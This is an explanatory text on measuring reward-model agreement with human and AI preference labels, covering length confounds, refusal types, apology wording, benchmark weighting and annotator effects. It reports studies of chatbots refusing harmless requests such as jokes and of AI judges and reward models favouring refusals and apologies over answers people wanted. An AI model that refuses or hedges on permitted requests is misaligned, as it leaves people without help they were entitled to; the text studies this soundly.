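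An analyst correlating length with score can pool responses to all prompts or compare only responses to the same prompt. Pooled correlations can mislead because a reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts. If a model gives high scores to essays and low scores to one-line factual answers, length and score will correlate even if length has no effect on which of two essays it scores higher. Refusals, which are usually short, can produce the same pattern.

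The correlation between a reward model's scores and response length can be very different across prompts and within a single prompt. Across all responses in RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores have a correlation of +0.27 with length, which looks like a mild preference for longer text. But on the mathematics problems, where the question stays the same, the model penalises verbosity. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts and found a mean absolute within-prompt correlation of only 0.10 across their five reward models. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues found within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. Different prompts and chatbots may account for some of that decline, since a correlation also depends on how much the sampled responses vary in length. An agreement rate compares two responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant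 one.

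## How refusals and their wording separate human labels, AI labels and reward models

In a refusal pair, exactly one of the two responses refuses the request. The labeller's choice depends on both whether the chatbot should have refused and how the refusal is worded. Whether to refuse is often a question of values, and a labeller who thinks the request is harmless has good reason to mark the refusal down. A labeller who accepts the refusal may still dislike it for being curt or preachy. A reward model can agree with the label for either of these reasons, or because of length, since refusals are usually shorter than answers.

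### Kinds of refusal

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) sorts responses by whether they attempt the task and by the concern or limitation they cite. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or propriety. A technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to current gold prices. A disclaimer mentions a concern or limitation but still attempts the task, as when a chatbot says that it doesn't encourage gambling and then supplies the betting formula. A response that declines and suggests a legal alternative still counts as a refusal, because it doesn't do what the user asked.

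Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, distinguish five strategies by how much the response gives the user:

- Direct refusal declines without elaboration.
- Explanation-based refusal declines and gives a reason.
- Redirection declines and offers related information.
- Partial compliance gives general information about the topic but leaves out the specifics, without mentioning that it has done so.
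- Full compliance answers the request completely.

Zheng and colleagues count partial compliance as refusal. It would probably count as an ordinary answer under Pasch's rules, because it neither declines the request nor mentions a limitation. The two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about how people react to refusals without disagreeing about how people react to any particular response.

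### How Arena voters treat refusals

Pasch analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one prompt and two responses. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on those labels and used it to label the rest. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all responses and technical refusals 3.2%.

Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals 4%. The overall refusal rates are higher because some refusals were compared with another refusal or a disclaimer, which is easier to beat than an ordinary answer.

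Ties lower these figures. Voters called a tie in 31% of comparisons involving an ordinary answer and in 41% of those involving an ethical refusal, perhaps because they had little reason to prefer either chatbot when both refused. Analysts usually drop ties when computing agreement rates. Without ties, ordinary answers won 52% of the time, technical refusals 26% and ethical refusals 14%.

Voters objected mostly to the missing answer and much less to the ethical concern. Ethical disclaimers won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. In a regression that adjusts for response length, similarity to the prompt and which chatbot wrote the response, an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 7 percentage points and an ethical refusal lowered it by 37.

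Voters also accepted ethical refusals more readily when the prompt looked harmful. Excluding ties, these refusals won only 20% of the time even on prompts flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects content such as hate speech and instructions for crime, compared with 11% on unflagged prompts. The tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that received ethical refusals; the rest included requests for jokes and ways to cheat at video games. Pasch also gives rates for individual categories of harm, but two pairs of categories have identical rates, which looks like a copying error.

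Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a 9-point higher win rate, after adjusting for other features. That probably overstates the effect of typical differences in length between refusals. The standard error for the refusal's own length is nearly five times that for the opposing response's length (0.029 against 0.006), which suggests that refusals vary in length only about a fifth as much as the responses they compete with. A typical difference in length between two ethical refusals would then go with a difference of about 2 points in win rate. Longer refusals also tend to contain explanations and alternatives, so even this effect may not come from length itself. For technical refusals, Pasch found no significant effect of length.

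### The same refusals judged by language models

In a follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena comparisons, with ties allowed.

| Response | Judge | Win | Loss | Tie | Wins excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Arena voters | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ordinary answer | GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 9% | 51% |
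| Ordinary answer | Llama 3 70B | 50% | 47% | 3% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | Arena voters | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| Ethical refusal | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Ethical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | Arena voters | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Technical refusal | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | 27% |

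Both AI judges rate ethical refusals much more favorably than the voters do, while all three rate technical refusals similarly. Pasch calls this difference a moderation bias but takes no position on whether the voters or the AI judges are right.

The gap between GPT-4o's and the voters' win rates for ethical refusals is 24 points if ties are excluded and 12 if each tie counts as half a win. GPT-4o rejected these refusals about as often as the voters did (50% against 51%), but it called fewer ties, and nearly all of the difference went to wins. It also called fewer ties on ordinary answers, but there the difference was split almost evenly between wins and losses.

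If refusals are short, a judge that gives less weight to length would penalise them less. This could explain part of GPT-4o's leniency towards refusals, but it can't explain Llama's. In Pasch's regressions, one extra standard deviation of length raised a response's chance of winning by 11 points with the voters, 6 with GPT-4o and 14 with Llama. After adjusting for length, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with the voters, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

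Pasch suggests that developers train language models to favor caution, and that the models then reward it when they act as judges. This is plausible, but comparing ethical with technical refusals doesn't isolate the effect of the reason given for refusing, because the requests also differ. Chatbots give ethical refusals to sensitive requests and technical refusals to requests for things like live data. The AI judges may differ from the voters over which requests are dangerous, or over how much a dangerous answer matters, even if they don't favor refusals in general.

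Suppose a reward model has learned from human votes to pick ethical refusals 14% of the time, and otherwise has nothing in common with either set of labels. For comparisons that involve an ethical refusal, the formula for two judges who share one habit gives 76% agreement with the human labels and 59% with GPT-4o's. Ethical refusals appear in at most 5.3% of the Arena pairs, so this 17-point gap would change the overall agreement rate by less than one point. If 60% of a dataset's pairs involved an ethical refusal, as might happen with safety prompts, the change would be about ten points.

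A general reluctance to refuse may be a value, unlike a preference for long responses. An analyst who removes it from the comparison has to say so, because the remaining agreement no longer reflects one of the things people disagree about.

### Ratings of the five strategies

Zheng and colleagues tested wording more directly. They had 480 people in the United States each put eight questions to chatbots and rate each response on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 evaluations. The researchers supplied a motive for each question. For example, someone asking how vaccines work might be a medical student or a speechwriter planning to claim falsely that vaccines are harmful. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance, one for each strategy. Each person saw four full answers and one response using each of the other strategies.

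The table shows average ratings implied by the published regression.

| Strategy | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

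Participants much preferred partial compliance to any open refusal. Partial compliance scored 2 points higher on satisfaction than a direct refusal, while an open refusal that gave a reason or an alternative scored about 0.7 points higher. A human label in a refusal pair can therefore depend heavily on which kind of refusal the pair contains.

The ratings don't separate the effect of wording from that of length, because Zheng and colleagues defined direct refusals as concise and full answers as comprehensive, and didn't ask GPT-4o to make the five responses equally long. The questions also seemed innocuous, so a preference for a full answer about balanced diets isn't evidence that people would prefer a full answer to a request for a weapon.

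Motive had less influence than one might expect. Compared with a full answer to a benign request, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.9 points when the motive was benign and by 3.3 points when it was malicious. Partial compliance lowered it by 1.6 points in both cases. Participants also rated direct refusals about one point more ethically appropriate when the motive was malicious. The results for direct refusals run against Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that people with malicious motives react more negatively to refusals than people with benign ones. Their regression can't establish that conclusion. It includes a term for whether the response suits the motive, but in this experiment the motive and the type of response completely determine that term, so the regression can't estimate the separate effects. Adding the coefficients still gives a reliable average satisfaction for each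 combination of motive and response type, and the satisfaction figures above compare those averages.

The researchers then scored the five kinds of response with five reward models and asked GPT-4o to rate them on a scale from −3 to 3. They used 45 questions that look harmless and 440 that look harmful, each asked with no motive, a benign motive and a malicious motive. On the harmless-looking questions, most of the reward models ranked responses very differently depending on motive, with full and partial compliance highest when it was benign and direct or explained refusals highest when it was malicious. On the harmful-looking questions, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, while others ranked it lower. A dataset's agreement rate could therefore depend a lot on which reward model an analyst chose.

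Reward models often ranked partial compliance last among the four strategies that Zheng and colleagues class as refusals, although people liked it best. Zheng and colleagues see this low ranking as one reason chatbots rarely use partial compliance. The conflict is clearest for questions asked with malicious motives, since they also report that the reward models favoured partial compliance when the question looked harmless and the motive was benign.

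It's less clear that this conflict reflects different values. Participants played the person asking, so those playing someone with a malicious motive were rating how well the chatbot had served that motive. Labellers for reward-model training data may instead be asked to judge whether a response is safe. Participants also didn't see the full answer next to the partial one, so they may not have noticed that anything was missing. A reward model might score partial compliance low simply because the response is vague. Length is another possible reason for a low score, since some recent reward models penalise longer responses and would tend to favour a one-line refusal.

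### Apologies that change nothing

An AI judge that prefers an apologetic refusal may be favouring the refusal rather than the apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) separated the two in *Safer or Luckier?* by adding an apology to responses without changing anything else. For example, they took a response containing ten tweets that promote the chemtrail conspiracy theory and added a sentence at the start in which the chatbot says it is sorry and cannot respond. The tweets still follow, so the response is no safer.

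In one study, 11 language models judged which of two responses was safer, or whether the two were equally safe. In one test, each pair consisted of a response and the same response with an apology added, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the apologetic version won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83, Claude 3 Haiku 67 and Llama 3 70B 66. Command R Plus scored −2, close to the ideal of 0, and Command R scored −49, so it favored the version without the apology.

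These scores exaggerate how much an apology matters in practice, because the two responses are nearly identical and the judge has little else to compare. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired responses from different chatbots and added the apology to every response from one of them. That chatbot's win rate rose by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 13 with GPT-4o and 6 with Llama 3 70B, but fell by 8 with Command R. In the same test, making responses wordier without changing their meaning shifted the win rate by at most 2 points.

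The judges reacted to wording that usually accompanies a refusal. None of the responses refused, so a preference for refusing can't explain these results. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80% of the safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, high agreement between an AI judge and people can't show whether the judge recognises safety or apologies. Their 2,303 pairs have this weakness to some degree. A judge's agreement with the human annotators, which ranged from 62% to 71%, was also a poor predictor of how much added wording changed its judgments.

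The annotators never saw the altered responses, so the experiment doesn't show that people are less susceptible. All the judges date from 2023 and 2024. The experiment also asked which response was safer, and that question puts more weight on signs of caution than Pasch's question, which was which response was better. An apology alone is unlikely to explain Pasch's results, because technical refusals often begin with one too, and GPT-4o judged those not much more favorably than the voters did.

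A reward model trained on labels from GPT-4 Turbo could learn to score apologies higher, which would raise its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo's labels and lower its agreement with Command R's.

### Why refusal and length are hard to separate

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs, each with one refusal and one answer, and the refusal is shorter in 900 of them. One labeller dislikes refusals and picks the answer 90% of the time, regardless of length. Another likes length and picks the longer response 90% of the time, whether or not it is a refusal. The table shows how often each labeller picks the answer.

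| Labeller | Refusal is shorter (900 pairs) | Refusal is longer (100 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes refusals | 90% | 90% |
| Prefers longer responses | 90% | 10% |

The two labellers behave identically on the 900 pairs where the refusal is shorter and differ only on the 100 where it is longer. Over all 1,000 pairs, the labeller who dislikes refusals picks the longer response 82% of the time, and so appears to have a strong preference for length. The labeller who prefers longer responses likewise picks the answer over the refusal 82% of the time, and so appears to dislike refusals.

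Because refusals are often short, a reward model that penalises length will score many of them higher, and an analyst could mistake it for a cautious model. An analyst could also mistake a preference for refusals, learned from safety data, for a length penalty, because the model will score many short responses higher.

The 100 informative pairs may also be unusual. A refusal that is longer than the competing answer probably contains an explanation or an alternative, unless the answer is very short. If a labeller accepts more refusals in those pairs, the reason may be length or the explanation. Separating the two requires comparing refusals and answers of similar length and, ideally, rewriting the same refusal at several lengths.

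### Errors in detecting refusals

All of these comparisons depend on knowing which responses are refusals. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Pasch hand-labelled 3,500 responses from pairs in which at least one response contained such a phrase. At least half of the responses therefore contained one, but only 35% of all the responses he labelled were refusals, so at most 70% of the matches were refusals. Many of the other matches were disclaimers followed by an attempt at the task. Phrase searches also miss refusals that use different wording.

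Pasch's trained classifier put 88% of held-out test responses in the correct one of five categories. Confusing a technical refusal with a technical disclaimer counts as an error, so its accuracy at telling refusals from non-refusals is likely higher. But the test responses came from the same filtered pairs, so the 88% may not hold for the rest of the Arena data, where refusals are much rarer.

Responses that the classifier labeled ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, whereas an ordinary answer wins about 35% of its comparisons with other ordinary answers. If the ordinary answers mislabeled as refusals were as good as the rest, they could make up at most roughly 12% of the responses with that label, because a larger share would have produced more wins.

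Human labels, the usual standard for a classifier, also need checking. A single person labelled Pasch's data. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the same responses, with a kappa of 0.67 against the human labels. When Pasch reviewed 50 of the disagreements, he upheld the human label in 49. In one surprising error, GPT-4 Turbo marked a playful response claiming to be able to bench press 100 pounds as a refusal. A second person labelling the responses without seeing the first person's labels would have been a stronger check, especially for borderline cases.

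Researchers also use ready-made classifiers such as WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content and refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used it, with manual checks, to label responses as refusing or complying. The prompts included dangerous requests, requests beyond a chatbot's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. Neither label fits a chatbot that responds to an incomplete question by asking for the missing details. The labels also don't distinguish a curt refusal from a helpful one.

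Partial compliance is the hardest kind of response to label because it contains no refusal phrase and may look like a slightly vague answer. Zheng and colleagues asked participants to rate how far each chatbot had complied on a seven-point scale. Partial compliance scored 1.3 points below full compliance, while open refusals scored 3.1 to 4.2 points below it. Participants saw partial compliance as much closer to answering than to refusing, although the researchers class it as a refusal. Where a dataset contains many such responses, it is safest to have several people label them and to report results both with partial compliance counted as refusal and with it counted as compliance.

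Classification errors put pairs in the wrong stratum, which distorts the smaller stratum more. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 refusal pairs and 9,000 pairs in which both responses answer. A classifier that misses 10% of the refusal pairs and wrongly flags 2% of the others produces a refusal stratum of 1,080 pairs, of which 180 don't belong. If a reward model agrees with the labels on 80% of real refusal pairs and 60% of the others, its measured rates are 77% and 60%, and the 20-point difference shrinks to about 16 points.

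If errors like these are unrelated to wording, they only make a difference harder to detect. But a detector that relies on apologies will put apologetic refusals in the refusal stratum and count blunter ones as answers. Since many AI judges favour apologies, the refusal stratum would then exaggerate how much their labels favour refusing.

### When chosen and rejected responses refuse equally often

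A quick check for refusal effects is to compare how often the chosen and rejected responses refuse. Suppose 72% of the chosen responses in a safety dataset refuse, and 73% of the rejected ones. It's tempting to conclude that refusal had no effect on the labels. But these totals are compatible with very different datasets, including this one:

| | Rejected response refuses | Rejected response answers |
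|---|---|---|
| Chosen response refuses | 52% | 20% |
| Chosen response answers | 21% | 7% |

Here 41% of the pairs are refusal pairs. The equal rates imply only that the refusal wins about half of them. We can't infer the number of refusal pairs from those rates, because the same totals could come from a dataset in which refusal pairs make up anything from 1% to 55%.

Refusals can win half the time and still affect the labels, because opposite preferences can cancel out, as they did for the judges who preferred shorter summaries and longer stories. If the labellers always preferred the refusal when the request was harmful and the answer when it was harmless, and about half of the refusal pairs came from each kind of request, refusal would have decided all of those labels. A reward model that followed the same rule and guessed on the remaining pairs would agree with the labels about 70% of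 the time.

Equal rates also give no information about the 52% of pairs in which both responses refuse. In those pairs the labeller can't choose between refusing and answering, so the wording of the refusal can strongly influence the label. To find out whether refusal affected the labels, an analyst has to look at the refusal pairs separately and split them by how harmful the request was.

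## How prompts, source models and annotators change the result

An overall agreement rate is an average over the pairs in a test set, so it depends on which kinds of prompt the set contains. Let w₁ be the share of pairs with the first type of prompt and A₁ the agreement rate on those pairs, and likewise for the other types. Then

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …, where the shares w add up to 1.

The shares alone can determine which of two reward models has the higher rate:

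| Reward model | Chat prompts | Safety prompts | 90% chat, 10% safety | 40% chat, 60% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| B | 75% | 60% | 73.5% | 66.0% |

The two models tie at 70% when chat prompts make up two-thirds of the pairs.

If two reward models are scored on the same test set, changing the mix of prompts can reverse their ranking only if each model is better on at least one type of prompt. When the rates come from different test sets, one rate can be higher on every type of prompt and still be lower overall, which is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose a reward model agrees with one group of labellers on 80% of chat prompts and 50% of safety prompts, and with a second group on 85% and 55%. If the first group's pairs are 90% chat and the second group's are 40% chat, the overall rates are 77% and 67%. The model agrees with the second group more often on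 both types of prompt, but its overall rate with that group is ten points lower.

Comparisons between human and AI labels can avoid the problem, because an AI judge can label the same pairs that people labelled. The problem is harder to avoid in comparisons between groups of people, who often label different prompts.

### Length effects that cancel

The length-only baseline is also an average over prompt types. If the longer response wins 65% of helpfulness pairs and 35% of an equal number of harmful-request pairs, where the shorter response is often a refusal, the pooled baseline is 50%, and length seems unrelated to the labels. But a rule that picks the longer response on helpfulness prompts and the shorter one on harmful requests would agree with 65% of the labels. A reward model can learn this rule because it takes the prompt as input, so the fair baseline for its agreement rate is 65%.

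The pooled baseline also changes with the prompt mix. It would be 62% if 90% of the prompts were helpfulness prompts and 47% if 40% were, with no change in the labellers' habits. A baseline from one dataset is therefore a poor estimate of the baseline for another.

### What a RewardBench score averages

The original *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a headline score depends on weighting. It has 2,985 pairs in four sections, plus a fifth section drawn from existing preference datasets.

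| Section | Pairs | Content | Weight in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Good and poor answers to ordinary prompts | 22.2% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Trick questions and subtly wrong answers | 22.2% |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals and answers to dangerous or dangerous-sounding prompts | 22.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and incorrect mathematics and code | 22.2% |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Test data from four existing preference datasets | 11.1% |

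In the first four sections of RewardBench, people verified which response was better. The Prior Sets section uses the labels from older datasets, and Lambert and colleagues gave it half weight because those labels are noisy and the tasks poorly defined. A RewardBench score of 80 therefore doesn't mean a model would agree with people on 80% of the prompts they write.

The weighting within sections also affects the score. Lambert and colleagues give mathematics and code the same total weight, so each mathematics pair counts 2.2 times as much as a code pair. They also weight the four datasets in Prior Sets equally, so a pair from the 221-pair dataset counts about 41 times as much as a pair from the 9,000-pair dataset.

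These choices affect the published ranking. RM-Mistral-7B leads StableLM-2-12B-chat by 79.3 to 77.4, but without Prior Sets, StableLM would lead by 81.0 to 79.8. StableLM is much better at reasoning (89.4% against 77.0%), but it agrees with only 48.4% of the labels in Prior Sets, compared with 75.3% for RM-Mistral. RM-Mistral is clearly better for predicting preference labels, but a reader interested in correct code might reasonably choose StableLM.

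In the same table, Prometheus-8x7B ranks just above Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B, by 75.3 to 74.8. Prometheus has no Prior Sets result, so its score averages four sections, while the Nous-Hermes score averages five. On the four sections they share, Nous-Hermes leads by 77.2 to 75.3.

The Safety section contains 490 pairs where the refusal is the right choice and 250 where the answer is the right choice. The questions in those 250 pairs are harmless but contain alarming words. Lambert and colleagues weight the section by number of pairs, so a rule that always picks the refusal would score 66%, and a rule that always picks the answer would score 34%.

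A cautious model that is right on 95% of the should-refuse pairs and 60% of the should-respond pairs would score 83.2% on Safety. A more permissive model that is right on 75% and 95% would score 81.8%. If the two kinds of pair had equal weight, the permissive model would lead by 85% to 77.5%. Reporting the two rates separately makes more sense, since a model can raise one at the expense of the other just by scoring refusals higher or lower.

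Frick and colleagues found in 2024 that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when they used the models to train chatbots. They also point out that the benchmark lacks diverse human preferences. A high score is therefore weak evidence about which chatbot people will like, though it may still be useful evidence about the specific skills tested in each section of the benchmark.

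### RewardBench 2 and equal weights for unequal domains

Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. They average the scores from six domains with equal weights, although the largest domain has nearly five times as many prompts as the smallest. The Focus domain tests whether a model scores an answer higher when it stays on topic. The Ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and its score depends partly on whether the model rates the correct answers about equally.

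| Domain | Share of prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 26.5% | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| Factuality | 25.5% | 75.5 | 79.9 |
| Safety | 24.1% | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Mathematics | 9.8% | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 8.6% | 61.9 | 50.0 |
| Ties | 5.5% | 81.1 | 72.9 |
| **Average, equal weights** | | **79.5** | **78.4** |
| **Average, weighted by prompts** | | **80.4** | **84.4** |

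Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an AI judge, has the highest published score. Weighting domains by number of prompts would put the Skywork reward model four points ahead, because it does better in the three largest domains. Neither average is the correct one. The number of prompts in a domain reflects how many passed filtering and manual checks, which has little to do with how often people ask such questions.

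The Safety domain may also reward a general preference for refusing. For each prompt, Malik and colleagues combine one response that doesn't comply with three that do. Taken literally, this means the non-compliant response is always correct, so a model that always scored refusals highest would get 100%. The same model would lose points on the should-respond pairs in the original RewardBench, so high scores on the two Safety sections may not reflect the same behaviour.

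Researchers also use different subsets of these benchmarks under the same names. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out of RewardBench 2 and sets aside 100 cases from each of the other domains for developing its method. That leaves 1,263 of the original 1,865 cases for testing. Only 60 of these cover precise instruction following, so a score near 50% in that domain would have a standard error of more than six points. Its results for the original RewardBench leave out Prior Sets. Its averages therefore cover a different mix of prompts from those on the published leaderboards.

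### The chatbot behind the response

The chatbots that wrote a test set's responses affect the result, as the prompts do. In RewardBench's Chat section, 290 of the 358 pairs compare responses from the same few chatbots, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Alpaca 7B. A reward model could do well on these pairs by recognising the stronger chatbot's style. Most of the top 20 models score above 90% on this section, which makes it hard to tell whether they are recognising style or judging the answers.

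Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that reward models can overrate particular chatbots. They had five reward models score many chatbots' answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval and compared the average scores with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings. Elo ratings come from chess and predict how often one competitor beats another. If chatbot O is rated d points above chatbot R, its expected win rate is

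P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with ties counting as half a win.

Reward scores generally rose with Elo, but some chatbots scored far higher than expected from their ratings. One was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned directly on preference data. Most of the others had been tuned similarly.

To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues calculate the win rate Q that the reward model's scores imply for the same two chatbots. Their mismatch degree is

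mismatch = |Q − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

A value of 0 means the reward model and the Arena voters imply the same win rate. For Gemma against GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. Zhu and colleagues then took the reward model with the largest mismatch, a version of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-5 sort the prompts into six categories. The last column below shows what each value would mean if voters preferred Gemma 40% of the time and the reward model overrated it in every category.

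| Prompt category | Mismatch degree | Implied reward-model win rate for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.894 | 94% |
| Others | 0.875 | 93% |
| Code generation | 0.736 | 84% |
| Creative writing | 0.538 | 72% |
| Instruction following | 0.411 | 65% |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 0.322 | 59% |

The reward model could therefore seem to agree fairly well with the voters on a test set of mostly mathematics questions, and badly disagree with them on one of mostly factual questions. These results cover one reward model and one pair of chatbots, so the order of the categories may differ for others.

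Some of the mismatch may also have nothing to do with the reward model. Arena visitors wrote the prompts behind the Elo ratings, whereas Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from existing datasets. They note that AlpacaEval's rankings correlate at 98% with the Arena's, but two prompt sets can produce similar rankings and different win rates. Voters may also like Gemma better on some types of prompt than on others. If P is the same in every category, that variation would show up as mismatch.

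Length explains little of this bias. In the data the reward model labelled, its preferred responses contained emojis 2.38 times as often as its rejected ones and bold text about 1.25 times as often, but the ratio for length was only 1.05.

To correct this, Zhu and colleagues add a constant to all of Gemma's scores so that its average win rate matches the Arena's, relabel the pairs using the adjusted scores, and retrain the reward model on them. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 71.4% with one constant for all prompts, and to 72.3% with a separate constant for each category. However, the method also lowers the scores of Gemma's good answers. After the correction, the emoji ratio fell to 0.61, so the new labels penalise emojis instead of rewarding them.

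### Style that predicts the winner

A reward model can also learn from its training labels which chatbots' responses tend to win. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* using two datasets in which people talked to chatbots and chose the responses they preferred. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, with responses from 21 chatbots. They also used a balanced English-language subset of Community Alignment, which has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, with every response written by one Llama model.

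For each dataset they trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets. Each person's pairs appeared in 20 of the subsets and were missing from the other 5. Verhoeven and colleagues could then compare how well the reward models predicted a label when they had trained on it and when they had not:

memorisation = P(correct label | pair in training) − P(correct label | pair held out).

A pair scores high if the reward models get it right only after training on it, which suggests that the pair is an exception to the patterns they learned from other people's labels. Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a second, much simpler model to predict these quantities from features such as response length, and estimated how much each feature contributed to its predictions.

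On PRISM, the identity of the chatbot was the strongest predictor of whether the reward models got a pair right, ahead of length and complexity. The reward models' input didn't include the names, but the models could detect the chatbots' styles. The reward models ranked the chatbots much as the participants did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. When a participant had preferred the response from a generally less popular chatbot, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on held-out pairs.

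Verhoeven and colleagues describe chatbot identity as an artefact of the dataset that doesn't cause human preferences. That is true of a chatbot's verbal tics, but people presumably prefer some chatbots because their answers are better. Identity therefore predicts quality, and an analyst who removes its effect entirely may also remove some agreement about quality. If the test set has the same 21 chatbots as the training data, the analyst can't tell whether a reward model is detecting good answers or just answers from good chatbots. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on chatbots that were absent from the training data.

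On PRISM, features measuring length and complexity had an average effect of 0.36 on the reward models' predictions for held-out pairs and 0.15 for training pairs. The models relied on length for unfamiliar pairs and memorised the exceptions. The pairs they memorised most included very brief preferred responses, some only one word long. The models also did much better when the preferred response complied with the request and the rejected one refused than when it was the other way round.

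An agreement rate on PRISM therefore depends partly on how many test pairs follow these patterns. In Community Alignment, two responses rarely differed in whether they complied, so the same tendency would rarely affect agreement there.

Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations. The held-out estimates are also noisy, because each pair was absent from only five training runs. Repeating the study with a reward model three times as large led to the same conclusions, but both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may depend less on such cues.

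### A recruitment wave that looks like a social group

All responses in Community Alignment come from one model, so chatbot identity can't affect the results. In this dataset, information about the participants was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. Most of the effect came from people with no more than a secondary education. The reward models did much worse on these people's pairs when the pairs were not in the training data.

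This result may come from how participants were recruited, rather than from reward models failing to reflect the values of less-educated people. Nearly all of the less-educated group came from a second recruitment wave, which supplied about 13% of participants and was added by the dataset's creators to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward models had memorised something specific to the wave.

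It's unclear from the evidence which explanation is right. Education and recruitment wave almost coincide: only about 2% of participants, about 15 people, had at most a secondary education and came from the first wave. The second wave could have differed in its instructions, its pay or the care people took, any of which might affect agreement. It could also have included people who really wanted different things from a chatbot. Comparing education levels within the first wave would help, but too few people in it had at most a secondary education.

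### When people write their own prompts

In Chatbot Arena, PRISM and most of Community Alignment, the person who chooses between the responses also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this makes the user a confounder, because a person's goals and background affect both what they ask and which response they prefer. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and like detailed responses. Labels for different kinds of prompts therefore come from different people.

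Suppose one group of annotators values helpfulness and asks a chatbot for assistance, while another values harmlessness and tries to provoke dangerous answers. A reward model may agree less with the second group because it gives less weight to harm than they do, or because it is worse at judging responses to provocative prompts, whoever labels them. Analysing each group separately can't distinguish these explanations, and nor can collecting more data in the same way, because neither group labels the other's prompts.

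Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this situation with a version of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset that adds synthetic labels for which response would win if someone judged the helpfulness pairs for harmlessness, and vice versa. They gave each reward model the objective to apply, and varied how often the prompt type matched that objective in training. At 50% the two are unrelated, and at 100% they always match, as in the original data.

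The table gives agreement rates for the paper's most robust reward model, which was trained so that its internal representation of a response would not indicate the labeller's objective. The last column is the average for the two kinds of test pair, weighted equally.

| Training pairs with matching prompt and objective | Agreement, matching test pairs | Agreement, switched test pairs | Equal mix |
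|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| 80% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| 90% | 68.4% | 58.9% | 63.7% |
| 100% | 68.4% | 53.5% | 61.0% |

A test set drawn from the original data would contain only matching pairs, and on those the model trained without any overlap appears two points better than the model trained on an even mix. On a test set with equal numbers of matching and switched pairs, the no-overlap model is four points worse, and on the switched pairs alone it is close to chance. Errors in the synthetic labels are unlikely to explain most of that drop, since the model trained on the even mix agrees with those labels 63.7% of the time.

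The special training helped only when there was some overlap to learn from. With 90% matching pairs, it reached 58.9% agreement on the switched pairs, compared with 55.9% for a standard design. With 100% matching pairs, the standard design did slightly better than the special training, at 54.9%.

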